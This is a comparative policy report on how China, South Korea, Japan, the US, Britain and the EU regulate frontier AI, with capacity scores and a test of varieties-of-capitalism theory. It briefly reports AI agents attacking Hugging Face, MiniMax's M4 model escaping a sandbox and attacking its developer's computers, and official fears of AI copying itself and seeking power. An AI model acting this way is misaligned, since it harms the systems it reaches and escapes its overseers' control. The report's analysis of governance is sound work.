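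By 31 October 2026 the register held 1,245 services, as well as 955 of these lighter entries, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each must display the name and number of the model it uses. Foreign companies go through the same procedure. Apple had registered its AI features for iPads and laptops, according to a November headline listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The CAC publishes only acceptances, so outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses.

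The procedure leaves large gaps in the regulation of frontier risk. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so experimental agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would not need to be registered. The rules also cover the service but not the underlying model, so published weights don't include the filters that officials test.

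Chinese officials could fairly easily add other tests to the self-assessments that developers already submit. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, suggests that regulators worried about biological weapons could ask developers to include that risk. This would require changing a form, whereas American officials would first need a law requiring developers to submit one.

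### Which dangers Chinese officials act on

Chinese officials do stop AI services, mostly because of their content. ChatYuan, one of the country's first chatbots, went offline in February 2023 within days of its launch, after users shared its gloomy answers about the Chinese economy. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, officials acted against more than 3,500 AI products. The CAC can take down services that skipped registration, and app stores must check compliance before listing an app (Chambers, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Prosecutors have also charged the founder of Alien Chat, a companion service, over pornographic content that its AI generated.

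China's government has written much more about catastrophic AI risk than it has required companies to do about it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to the first version of TC260's safety framework, from September 2024, whose drafters thought future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and a third version followed in September 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control.

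In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that told developers of AI agents to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. But the AI clause that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China. The government announced plans for a national AI law in 2023 but still had none on 3 November 2026, when a planning commission official promised to speed up the legislation, as reported in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

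Lawyers describe China's method as "small-incision" legislation. Regulators write a narrow rule for each technology or use as it causes concern, and rely on general data and cybersecurity laws for the rest (Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026)). This is quicker than passing a law like the AI Act, and by the summer of 2026 it had produced rules on human-like companions and guidelines on agents. It works best for harms officials have already seen, such as a teenager's attachment to a chatbot, and gives them no obvious starting point for harms that have never happened.

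Chinese courts will do little to fill the gap. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court wants judges to hold providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault. Its commentary adds that developers owe a higher duty of care for more autonomous systems. A victim would still have to get evidence from the company, and Chinese plaintiffs lack the broad powers to demand documents that American plaintiffs have.

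As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known case of Chinese officials stopping a model because it might cause a catastrophe, but companies had held back some releases. MiniMax found that its M4 model could break published encryption schemes, escape a sandbox and attack the company's own computers. It removed some capabilities from the public version and offered them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

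DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December, described in 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The company compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It can release a model weaker than the best open-weight model after ordinary safety tests. One that matches or beats it needs further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If a model also matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish its weights only when tests show a sufficient margin of safety. It sensibly runs these tests without the filters that protect its online service.

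DeepSeek's safety standard is weak because the bar for its next model drops if a competitor publishes a dangerous open-weight model, even though the world is no safer. No law obliges DeepSeek to keep its promises, and 刘 doubts that companies will do so when safety conflicts with profit.

DeepSeek has also paid for an outside check. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. These terms are much better than those European testing firms had with carmakers, but the developer still chose the tester. The government's role is mostly to offer such testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, invites companies each year to submit models for safety evaluation and gives them certificates (ChinAI's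 *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026).

### Command, partnership or crackdown?

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that the relationship between the Chinese state and private AI companies is more of a negotiation than control from the top. Many writers instead describe the companies as carrying out what the Communist Party decides, and the registration system and the speed with which unwelcome services disappear support that view.

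A study of 15 companies that the Chinese government named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019 found that the state owned 6.17% of them on average and had no stake in ten. The state can influence companies more subtly through golden shares, which are stakes of about 1% that can carry a seat on the board and a veto over major decisions. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, so the regulator is in effect a shareholder in companies it regulates.

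Companies also influence the state. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used a seat on China's top political advisory body to propose rules that would help self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. Local officials, whose promotion depends partly on economic results, compete to attract AI companies by offering subsidies and light enforcement. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis commercially, although China had no national law on who would be liable for a crash. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian.

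Cheng and Lim relied on public documents, which they acknowledge cannot capture every channel of state influence. A phone call from an official, for example, would not appear in an annual report. Their list of champions also predates today's frontier developers, so it omits DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. But a more recent case fits their account. Between the draft and final versions of the 2026 rules on data security assessments, regulators eased the burden on business on almost every contested point (Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026)).

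In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang describes how China's regulation of its technology companies cycles between leniency and harshness. Officials at first leave a promising industry alone, partly because agencies hesitate to act against a business the leadership favours. Problems build up until the leaders change their minds. Agencies then compete to show their loyalty, and because courts rarely restrain them, they go too far. This alarms investors and hurts growth, so the leadership tells the agencies to ease off.

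China's treatment of its internet companies has swung from lenient to strict and back. After more than a decade of light regulation, officials stopped Ant's share sale in 2020, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in 2021 and removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores that summer. By 2023 ministers were courting the same companies again. In a 2025 article on AI, Zhang argued that China's rules for generative AI offered the public little protection and mainly signalled support to the industry, and warned that this leniency could lead to accidents.

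Zhang's account fits the evidence on frontier AI better than the idea of constant control does, and it is consistent with the bargaining that Cheng and Lim found. It is also worrying, because a sudden crackdown can repair a lending market but comes too late once people have downloaded a model's weights. The best evidence that China might act in time is Ant, where officials intervened before the company's lending business had caused a crisis. However, they did so days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly insulted financial regulators, so observers still argue about how much the decision had to do with risk.

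### South Korea's ministry with two jobs

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is much closer to a Western law on frontier AI. Its safety duties cover models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

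The Act's implementing decree narrows this considerably. A model must also use the most advanced techniques and pose a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, officials said that no model anywhere met all the conditions. Anthropic has since released Mythos, so that judgement probably needs revising.

The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in roughly every half minute. The ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users they are dealing with generative AI, failing to appoint a Korean agent when required, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that skips its risk assessment therefore cannot be fined until officials notice, issue an order and find that the developer has disobeyed it. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for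 at least the first year.

The Act gives officials stronger powers than the fine suggests, since they can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to suspend what it is doing. It also covers foreign developers whose AI affects the Korean market, and the largest of them must appoint an agent in Korea. Haggard and McKinney (2026) conclude in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that the rules will apply to every frontier developer, because all of them have Korean users. The ministry is still writing the guidelines on what a safety evaluation must involve, and expects to continue into 2027.

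Haggard and McKinney, who are former American diplomats or worked closely with them on AI diplomacy, go further and expect the most consequential decisions on AI governance to come from Seoul and Tokyo for at least 18 months. That seems unlikely when South Korea's fine is only $20,000. Korean guidelines could still influence what developers test and how they report incidents, particularly if other governments copy them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) makes a similar case for middle powers in general. Since nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its answers, authority passes to institutions that certify and audit models. A country like South Korea can build those without leading the technology, but it would still need access to the models.

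The ministry that enforces the Act also has the job of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. In July 2025 the government launched a competition to develop a Korean foundation model from scratch. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) describes how Naver, which had led the campaign for a national model, was eliminated. Its entry was not considered Korean enough because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model to process images.

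Naver's elimination is evidence that the state can restrain companies. Officials set a condition, checked the technical details and removed a favourite that failed, much as Amsden described them doing with exporters. But the condition concerned the model's origin, not its safety. If the ministry had to suspend one of the remaining entries over a safety problem, it would delay its own flagship project. Japan had the same arrangement in nuclear power before Fukushima, with one ministry responsible for both promoting the industry and overseeing its safety.

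### How Japan regulates by asking

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 has no penalties. It creates a headquarters led by the prime minister, tells companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate cases where AI harms people's rights and then offer guidance and advice. According to Haggard and McKinney, the Act sets national objectives instead of imposing obligations on developers, and leaves the details to ministries.

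In administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), Japanese officials ask a company to do something they have no legal power to order. Companies have often obeyed because the same officials controlled something else they needed. In Johnson's classic example, MITI asked steelmakers to cut production in 1965. Sumitomo Metals refused, but gave in after MITI threatened to limit its coking coal imports to what it would need for its production quota. Companies also accept guidance more easily if their competitors receive the same request, since complying doesn't put them at a disadvantage. A company that expects to deal with a ministry for decades also has reason to avoid a quarrel over one decision.

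Japanese law has since limited the threats. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a local government that kept withholding a building permit from a developer who had clearly refused its guidance. The 1993 Administrative Procedure Act makes compliance with such guidance voluntary and forbids officials to punish companies that decline. MITI's successor also has far fewer favours to withhold, because Japan gave up its controls on foreign currency and technology imports long ago.

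Japan's government has tried guidance on foreign AI companies at least twice. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after the company's video generator, Sora 2, produced clips full of anime characters. Days before ministers publicised the request, OpenAI had announced that it would give rights holders more control. In January 2026 the government asked X to stop Grok from making sexualised images of real people. X restricted the tool that month, but Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok and Britain had opened an investigation. Japan's requests may have helped, but neither case shows that they would have worked alone, and both concerned visible harms that were embarrassing the companies worldwide.

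Persuading a developer to delay a model it considers safe would be much harder. Japan's main leverage is that foreign developers want to do business there. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to work with the Digital Agency on AI tools for civil servants, and a ministry that buys a company's products can ask it difficult questions. Guidance is fast because officials need no new law and can change their request when the technology changes. Its great disadvantage is that requests often stay private, so if a developer ignores one, the public may never learn that officials were worried.

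### What the pandemic showed about coordination

The COVID-19 pandemic provides rare evidence of how well developmental states can steer companies in a hurry. *Leveraging Coordination Capacity* (Yen, 2025) compares South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. All three contained the virus well in 2020, but South Korea concentrated on test kits, Taiwan on masks and Singapore on securing vaccines early.

Yen's explanation is that each state could mobilise the industries it already knew. To get supplies quickly, officials have to find out who can make them and bring together the people whose cooperation they need. Trust and working contacts from before the crisis make both steps faster. South Korea has traditionally dealt directly with its large conglomerates. Taiwan's economy consists mostly of small specialised firms, so its officials are used to organising whole supply chains. Singapore's officials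 are used to attracting multinational companies.

South Korea responded very quickly to Covid-19 at first. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases, health officials met representatives of more than 20 medical companies and promised to approve a test quickly. They approved the first one about a week later.

A state's capacity to coordinate with industry therefore depends on its officials' relationships with particular companies. South Korean officials know Samsung and SK Hynix very well, and they are getting to know the companies competing to build a national model. They have no comparable history with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models pose a greater risk. Japan is in much the same position. China is the exception because its officials have long-standing contacts with some of the companies building its most capable models.

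The pandemic evidence is a limited guide to regulation. Yen studied three successes and explains why they differed, so the comparison cannot show that developmental states do better than others. The companies also wanted to make test kits, so officials had to solve problems of timing, information and trust but did not have to make anyone give up a profitable product. Approving a test quickly is also weak evidence that officials would be willing to refuse one.

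### Can the promoter also say no?

Some scholars think globalisation and democracy ended the developmental state, while Yen sides with those who think it adapted. The South Korean government now looks more like a supplier to AI companies than a planner. *From Developmental State to Platform State* describes it as providing data, computing power and standards, and using temporary exemptions from regulation to encourage private innovation. Japan has kept the habits of the developmental state but lost most of its means of directing industry. China has plenty of those means, but its private frontier developers and competing local governments have little in common with the single skilled ministry that Johnson described.

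In all three countries, officials' power over companies has mattered most where national leaders had a clear priority.

| | What officials can give or withhold | What they have mainly used it for |
|---|---|---|
| China | Registration, app-store listings, subsidies, permits | Controlling content and supporting national champions |
| South Korea | Funding and computing power for home-grown models | Reducing dependence on foreign models |
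| Japan | Public requests, government contracts | Promoting AI; asking for changes over copyright and sexualised images |

Promoting an industry helps a state regulate it. Officials who fund a model can learn how its developer trained it without a court order, and they can withdraw the money. An American regulator would need Congress to grant it both powers. But promotion also gives officials a reason not to look for problems, and in Wuhan and in Japan's nuclear industry they often didn't look.

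South Korea could test, with little extra effort, whether guiding industry helps a state regulate it more firmly. The government gives the teams in its national model competition computing power and judges their work in rounds. It could require teams to pass independent tests for cyberattack and biological misuse before reaching the next round, and let someone outside the ministry decide whether they had passed. Officials have already disqualified Naver over an image component, so they could also disqualify a team for failing a safety test.

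## How do the countries compare, and does the type of capitalism explain the differences?

South Korea's ministry can order a developer to suspend its work but has few people able to test a model, while Britain has the testers but cannot issue orders. To compare such different strengths, the table below scores six jurisdictions from 0 to 4 on each of the five parts of regulatory capacity. A score of 0 means no capacity, 2 means enough to act in some cases, and 4 means about as much as any state has today, which may still be too little. The scores measure capacity, not how strict the rules are. They are this report's own judgements on the evidence up to early December 2026, and many could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

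| | Reach | Legal authority | Expertise | Access to information | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there | 2: export controls and state laws, but no federal statute on frontier AI | 3: CAISI's few testers are highly skilled, and the NSA knows cyberattacks | 3: five developers volunteer models, and courts can demand documents | 2: officials held back three models, but by secret criteria |
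| China | 3: its own developers are within reach, the American ones mostly not | 3: public chatbots need approval, internal use does not | 2: state institutes test models, but regulators mostly check content | 2: a file on every public chatbot, little on unreleased models | 2: officials can punish any company but want national champions |
| EU | 2: a market of 450 million people, but the leading developers are abroad | 3: officials can inspect, fine and withdraw, with doubts about unreleased models | 2: 36 people in the safety evaluation unit, plus contractors | 2: a right to examine models, but a blog post revealed the Hugging Face attack | 3: the Commission refused industry a pause but must fear American tariffs |
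| United Kingdom | 2: Google DeepMind is in London, its parent in California | 1: no statute on frontier models | 4: more than 100 technical staff | 3: regular early access, which developers can end | 1: testers need developers' goodwill, and ministers want their investment |
| South Korea | 1: foreign developers have users there, and home-grown ones trail | 2: officials can inspect and suspend, but the top fine is $20,000 | 1: a new institute with plans for about 30 staff | 1: officials can demand documents but have no general right to early tests | 2: officials disqualified Naver, but the same ministry promotes AI |
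| Japan | 1: foreign developers want customers and contracts there | 1: requests and guidance without penalties | 1: about 30 staff in 2025 | 1: no right to examine models | 2: no frontier developer to protect, but a policy of promoting AI |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on the scores for legal authority. It reviews 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Only the EU and South Korea had binding rules in force that require developers across the economy to assess their models' risks. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU AI Office had the power to act on its findings.

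These findings support placing the EU and South Korea above Britain and Japan. But Schwab and colleagues based their criteria partly on the EU's AI Act, a choice that favours the EU, and they recorded each body's powers without checking its staff or budget. A Japanese expert also told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", which would justify a higher score for Japan. However, the expert's example was the screening of telecoms suppliers, and Japanese telecoms companies probably depend on their ministry much more than OpenAI does.

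### How secure is the ranking?

| | Average | Place by average | Weakest score | Place by weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8 | 1 | 2 | Joint 1 |
| China | 2.4 | Joint 2 | 2 | Joint 1 |
| EU | 2.4 | Joint 2 | 2 | Joint 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2.2 | 4 | 1 | Joint 4 |
| South Korea | 1.4 | 5 | 1 | Joint 4 |
| Japan | 1.2 | 6 | 1 | Joint 4 |

An average lets a strong part make up for a weak one, whereas using the weakest score assumes that a regulator is only as strong as its weakest part. Britain loses most when the weakest score replaces the average. It is well ahead of South Korea on average but level with it on the weakest score, because excellent testers cannot make up for missing legal powers. The United States also loses its sole lead. Multiplying the five scores, as Bach and Newman might, gives the same order as the average but much wider gaps, with 144 for the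 United States, 72 each for China and the EU, 24 for Britain, 4 for South Korea and 2 for Japan.

The American score for autonomy is probably the most open to dispute. The administration held back models against their developers' wishes, and California has sued OpenAI, which could justify a 3. But a 1 could also be defended, because people close to the president made the federal decisions without published criteria, and the White House dismissed a CAISI director who had worked for a company it disliked. A 1 would lower the American average to 2.6, and the United States would still lead. If countries are ranked by their weakest part, it would drop from joint first to joint third, alongside Britain, South Korea and Japan.

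Changing any single score by one point would not move the United States out of first place on the average, or lift South Korea or Japan out of the bottom two. The middle rankings are much less secure, since one more point would put Britain level with China and the EU. The American lead also depends on the reach criterion. If reach is left out, the United States and the EU tie at 2.5, and China and Britain tie at 2.25.

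### Do the predictions hold up?

Testing the theory requires assigning each jurisdiction a type of capitalism. The United States and Britain are liberal market economies. The EU is treated here as coordinated because seven of Hall and Soskice's ten coordinated economies are members, although France, Italy and Ireland fit badly. China, Japan and South Korea are treated as developmental states, though the label is awkward for China and old for Japan. The table compares what each jurisdiction has done to monitor, license and constrain AI with what the theory predicts for its type.

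| | Monitor | License | Constrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mixed: a lawsuit exposed undisclosed incidents, but CAISI also learned a lot from voluntary access | Miss: the president's advisers, not an independent agency, decided on releases | Mixed: Washington acted before any visible harm, while California took four months to sue |
| United Kingdom | Miss: developers gave officials deep access without legal compulsion | Untested: no law requires approval | Hit: officials investigated Grok once the harm was visible |
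| EU | Untested: the leading developers are outside Europe's associations and works councils | Mixed: most leading Western developers signed the code, but independent experts wrote it, and quickly | Hit: the Commission prefers discussion and has ordered nothing so far |
| China | Hit: officials know the companies well and watch content more than catastrophic risk | Hit: registration began within nine months of ChatGPT's release, and regulators have eased other rules for business | Untested: no publicly known decision to stop a model over catastrophic risk |
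| South Korea | Hit: the ministry knows the teams it funds and checked a model's origin, not its safety | Miss: there is no licence, and a favourite lost its place | Untested: the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year |
| Japan | Untested: officials have no favoured frontier developer to know well | Miss: Japan gave up the controls that would have made a licence easy | Untested: the government has only made requests |

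Of the 18 predictions, five were right, four were wrong, three had mixed results and six have not been tested by events. Guessing by coin toss would get at least five of the nine clear results right half the time. This comparison is crude because the predictions are not independent and some were easier to meet than others. For instance, the Commission's preference for discussion could equally come from having had its powers for only four months.

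The count also depends on how countries are classified. Hall and Soskice classed Japan as coordinated, which makes its practice of asking companies for changes a hit and means its lack of a licence is no longer a miss. The result is then six hits and three misses, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a quarter of the time. *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020* (2025) creates a bigger problem for the theory because it puts Germany, Britain and France in the same statistical cluster. If Britain and Germany share a type, the theory cannot explain why Britain built a testing institute without a law while the EU passed a law and hired few testers.

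American licensing is the most serious case that the type of capitalism fails to explain. A few officials held back three of the country's most capable models, and no publicly known lawsuit stopped them.

### Other explanations

The differences among the countries track the presence of frontier developers more closely than the type of capitalism. Among the six, only the United States and China have made developers wait for official approval before releasing a model. Both have leading developers at home, but their economic systems are very different. Hosting developers does not determine how a state uses its power, since Chinese officials have mostly looked for forbidden content and American officials for skill at cyberattacks. Hosting may also be partly a result of the type of capitalism, if Hall and Soskice are right about radical innovation.

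Schwab and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 public bodies in their study existed before they were given a role in overseeing AI, and that the duties usually fell on whoever those bodies already supervised. For example, a financial regulator might write rules for banks that use AI while no one writes rules for the company that trained the model. This supports the idea that governments fall back on the institutions they have, but those institutions are tied more to particular sectors than to national types of capitalism.

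Security rivalry explains why Washington changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos. The government has also wanted the technology for itself. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), an opinion piece, describes how the administration blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year and the company filed two federal lawsuits in response. By late May, a California court had temporarily blocked the ban on using Claude, while an appeals court in Washington looked likely to uphold the government's decision. The theory predicts that American companies will go to court, and Anthropic did, but over its treatment as a supplier.

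Rivalry is a problematic explanation because it can account for almost anything. Fear of China is a reason both to keep a dangerous model off the market and to let American companies move faster, so either policy would seem to confirm the explanation. CERRE lists national security among the aims that governments pursue through AI rules, along with preventing harm, protecting rights and supporting industry. Testing the explanation would require knowing in advance which aim would take priority.

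Party politics explains some changes within countries that the type of capitalism cannot. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, although the type of capitalism in the United States had not changed. But the Trump administration then restricted three models in 2026, so policy can also change without a change of party. In Britain, a Conservative government created the testing institute, and a Labour government kept it but postponed the law that Labour had promised.

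Constitutional structure also helps explain who regulates AI, though it is a weaker guide to how strongly they can do it. California could sue OpenAI while the White House was negotiating with it, because American states have their own laws and prosecutors. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* attributes the growing conflict between the states and Washington partly to Silicon Valley's influence on federal policy, and argues that the EU's structure allows one set of rules for all its members. China, Britain, Japan and South Korea all have unitary governments, but their scores for legal authority range from 1 to 3.

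Public opinion seems a poor explanation for differences between countries. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other two features.

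The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, whose governments had taken very different approaches. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey Japan or South Korea, and they asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not about loss of control.

Public opinion may do more to explain change over time. The survey came before the Hugging Face attack, and Lundgren and Tallberg expect views on AI to respond to prominent events, as views on nuclear energy have. The bills before Congress became much tougher after that summer's incidents. Legislators may have been responding to voters, but they had also learned new facts about the models, and nobody has separated the two effects.

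### What the statistical and document studies can tell

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more careful scoring method than the one above. Evaluators first list every official document in force on a chosen date. They then score 25 criteria from 1 to 5, citing the passage that justifies each score, and mark a criterion as not scorable if they cannot find enough evidence. At least two people should score independently and publish how far they agreed. Only one judge scored the six jurisdictions above.

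The criteria fall into five categories with equal weight, only one of which concerns serious AI risks. If C₁ to C₅ are the category averages, the overall score is

S = (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅) / 5

A country with the lowest possible score on risk and the highest on the other four categories would therefore get (1 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 4.2 out of 5. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly tell readers to look at the category scores before the total.

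So far the method has been illustrated with only one item, the legal force of the main AI documents. The EU and South Korea both get 5 and Singapore gets 2. South Korea's 5 is correct, since its law is binding, but it also shows that legal force is a poor guide to enforcement. The method also leaves out state and provincial law unless the evaluator decides otherwise, so the American score would omit the California, New York and Illinois laws.

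Statistical studies have had difficulty measuring safety. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Its title refers to Chinese emperors who had the final say but saw only the documents their ministers let through. Niu argues that officials who rely on AI to sort and draft their papers could end up in the same position, and that well-run digital administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them.

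To test part of this, Niu compared a United Nations index of online public services with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. When a country's index rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. With only ten countries, the 95% range is wide, from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one. A second model gave a clearer result but could use only six countries. Among countries with recorded incidents, the index had no detectable link with the number of incidents.

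Niu warns against concluding that capable governments make AI safer, because the database contains only what journalists and others have reported. Australia and the Netherlands had highly digital administrations when automated systems wrongly pursued people over welfare payments, and the harm built up for a long time before it became a scandal. Frontier developers' incidents can also stay hidden, as many of OpenAI's apparently did until California investigated. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which draws 1,123 incidents from the same database, likewise describes them as publicly visible failures, not a complete count.

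In an appendix to Niu's paper, coordinated market economies were about 30 percentage points less likely than liberal ones to have any recorded incident in a given year, after allowing for population, income and urbanisation. Their companies may cause fewer failures, but most liberal economies are English-speaking, so heavier coverage in the English-language press could produce the same gap. The comparison also does not allow for the size of each country's AI industry. The same appendix implies that coordinated economies export about six times as much high technology as liberal ones, which suggests that a few unusual countries account for the results.

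Other researchers have grouped governments by the content of their policy documents. Kumar and colleagues coded 24 policy documents from 2018 to 2025 and found five models, which they attribute to political and economic institutions. Their market-driven model for the United States fits the documents well but not the restrictions of 2026. They also put Japan and Singapore in a group with Australia, a liberal market economy. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* grouped 56 national AI strategies by theme, and its groups mix types of capitalism even more. It put France and Germany with Canada, New Zealand and Malaysia, and Britain and Australia with the United States, Brazil and Ethiopia. A strategy describes what a government wants, which may explain why countries with such different institutions write similar ones.

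Very few studies apply theories of capitalism to AI rules. *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation* compares the United States and China, and cites Hall and Soskice's observation that liberal economies deregulated much further than coordinated ones. China did adopt binding AI rules before the United States, but the two countries differ in almost every respect, so comparing them cannot show that their economic systems were the reason. Chauhan and Perera (2024), writing in *French Politics*, propose a research approach, not yet tested, that starts with what workers and firms want and how institutions combine those wishes. They point out that AI affects well-paid professionals more than earlier automation did, so its politics may differ from those of factory robots.

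Comparisons in this field also go out of date quickly. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), dated October 2024, described California's SB 1047 as awaiting the governor's signature, although he had vetoed it the month before.

### Why six cases cannot settle the cause

Six jurisdictions are too few to separate the effect of the type of capitalism from the effects of the five rival explanations. Even if each of these six factors could take only two values, such as hosting a frontier developer or not, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the jurisdictions could cover at most six. Some explanations also coincide. The United States and China are the only two of the six with several leading developers, and they are also each other's main rivals, so comparing the six cannot separate the effect of hosting from that of rivalry.

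The cases are not independent, so counting each as a separate response to similar conditions would exaggerate the evidence. The United States and Britain announced their testing institutes around the same summit in November 2023, and New York and Illinois copied most of California's law.

There has also been little enforcement so far, since California's law, South Korea's law and the Commission's enforcement powers have all been in force for less than a year. Nobody has seen how any of these regulators would handle a model about to cause a catastrophe. A country could look capable in 2026 because its officials faced few hard cases that year.

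Comparing how several governments treat the same conduct would be more informative, because the company and the harm stay the same. Japan responded to Grok's sexualised images with a request, as its traditions would suggest, but liberal Britain and the mostly coordinated EU both opened investigations. The Hugging Face attack may provide a better test, since California is already suing OpenAI over it. If the Commission also opens a formal investigation, researchers can compare how much each learns from OpenAI, how long each takes, and whether the company changes anything as a result.
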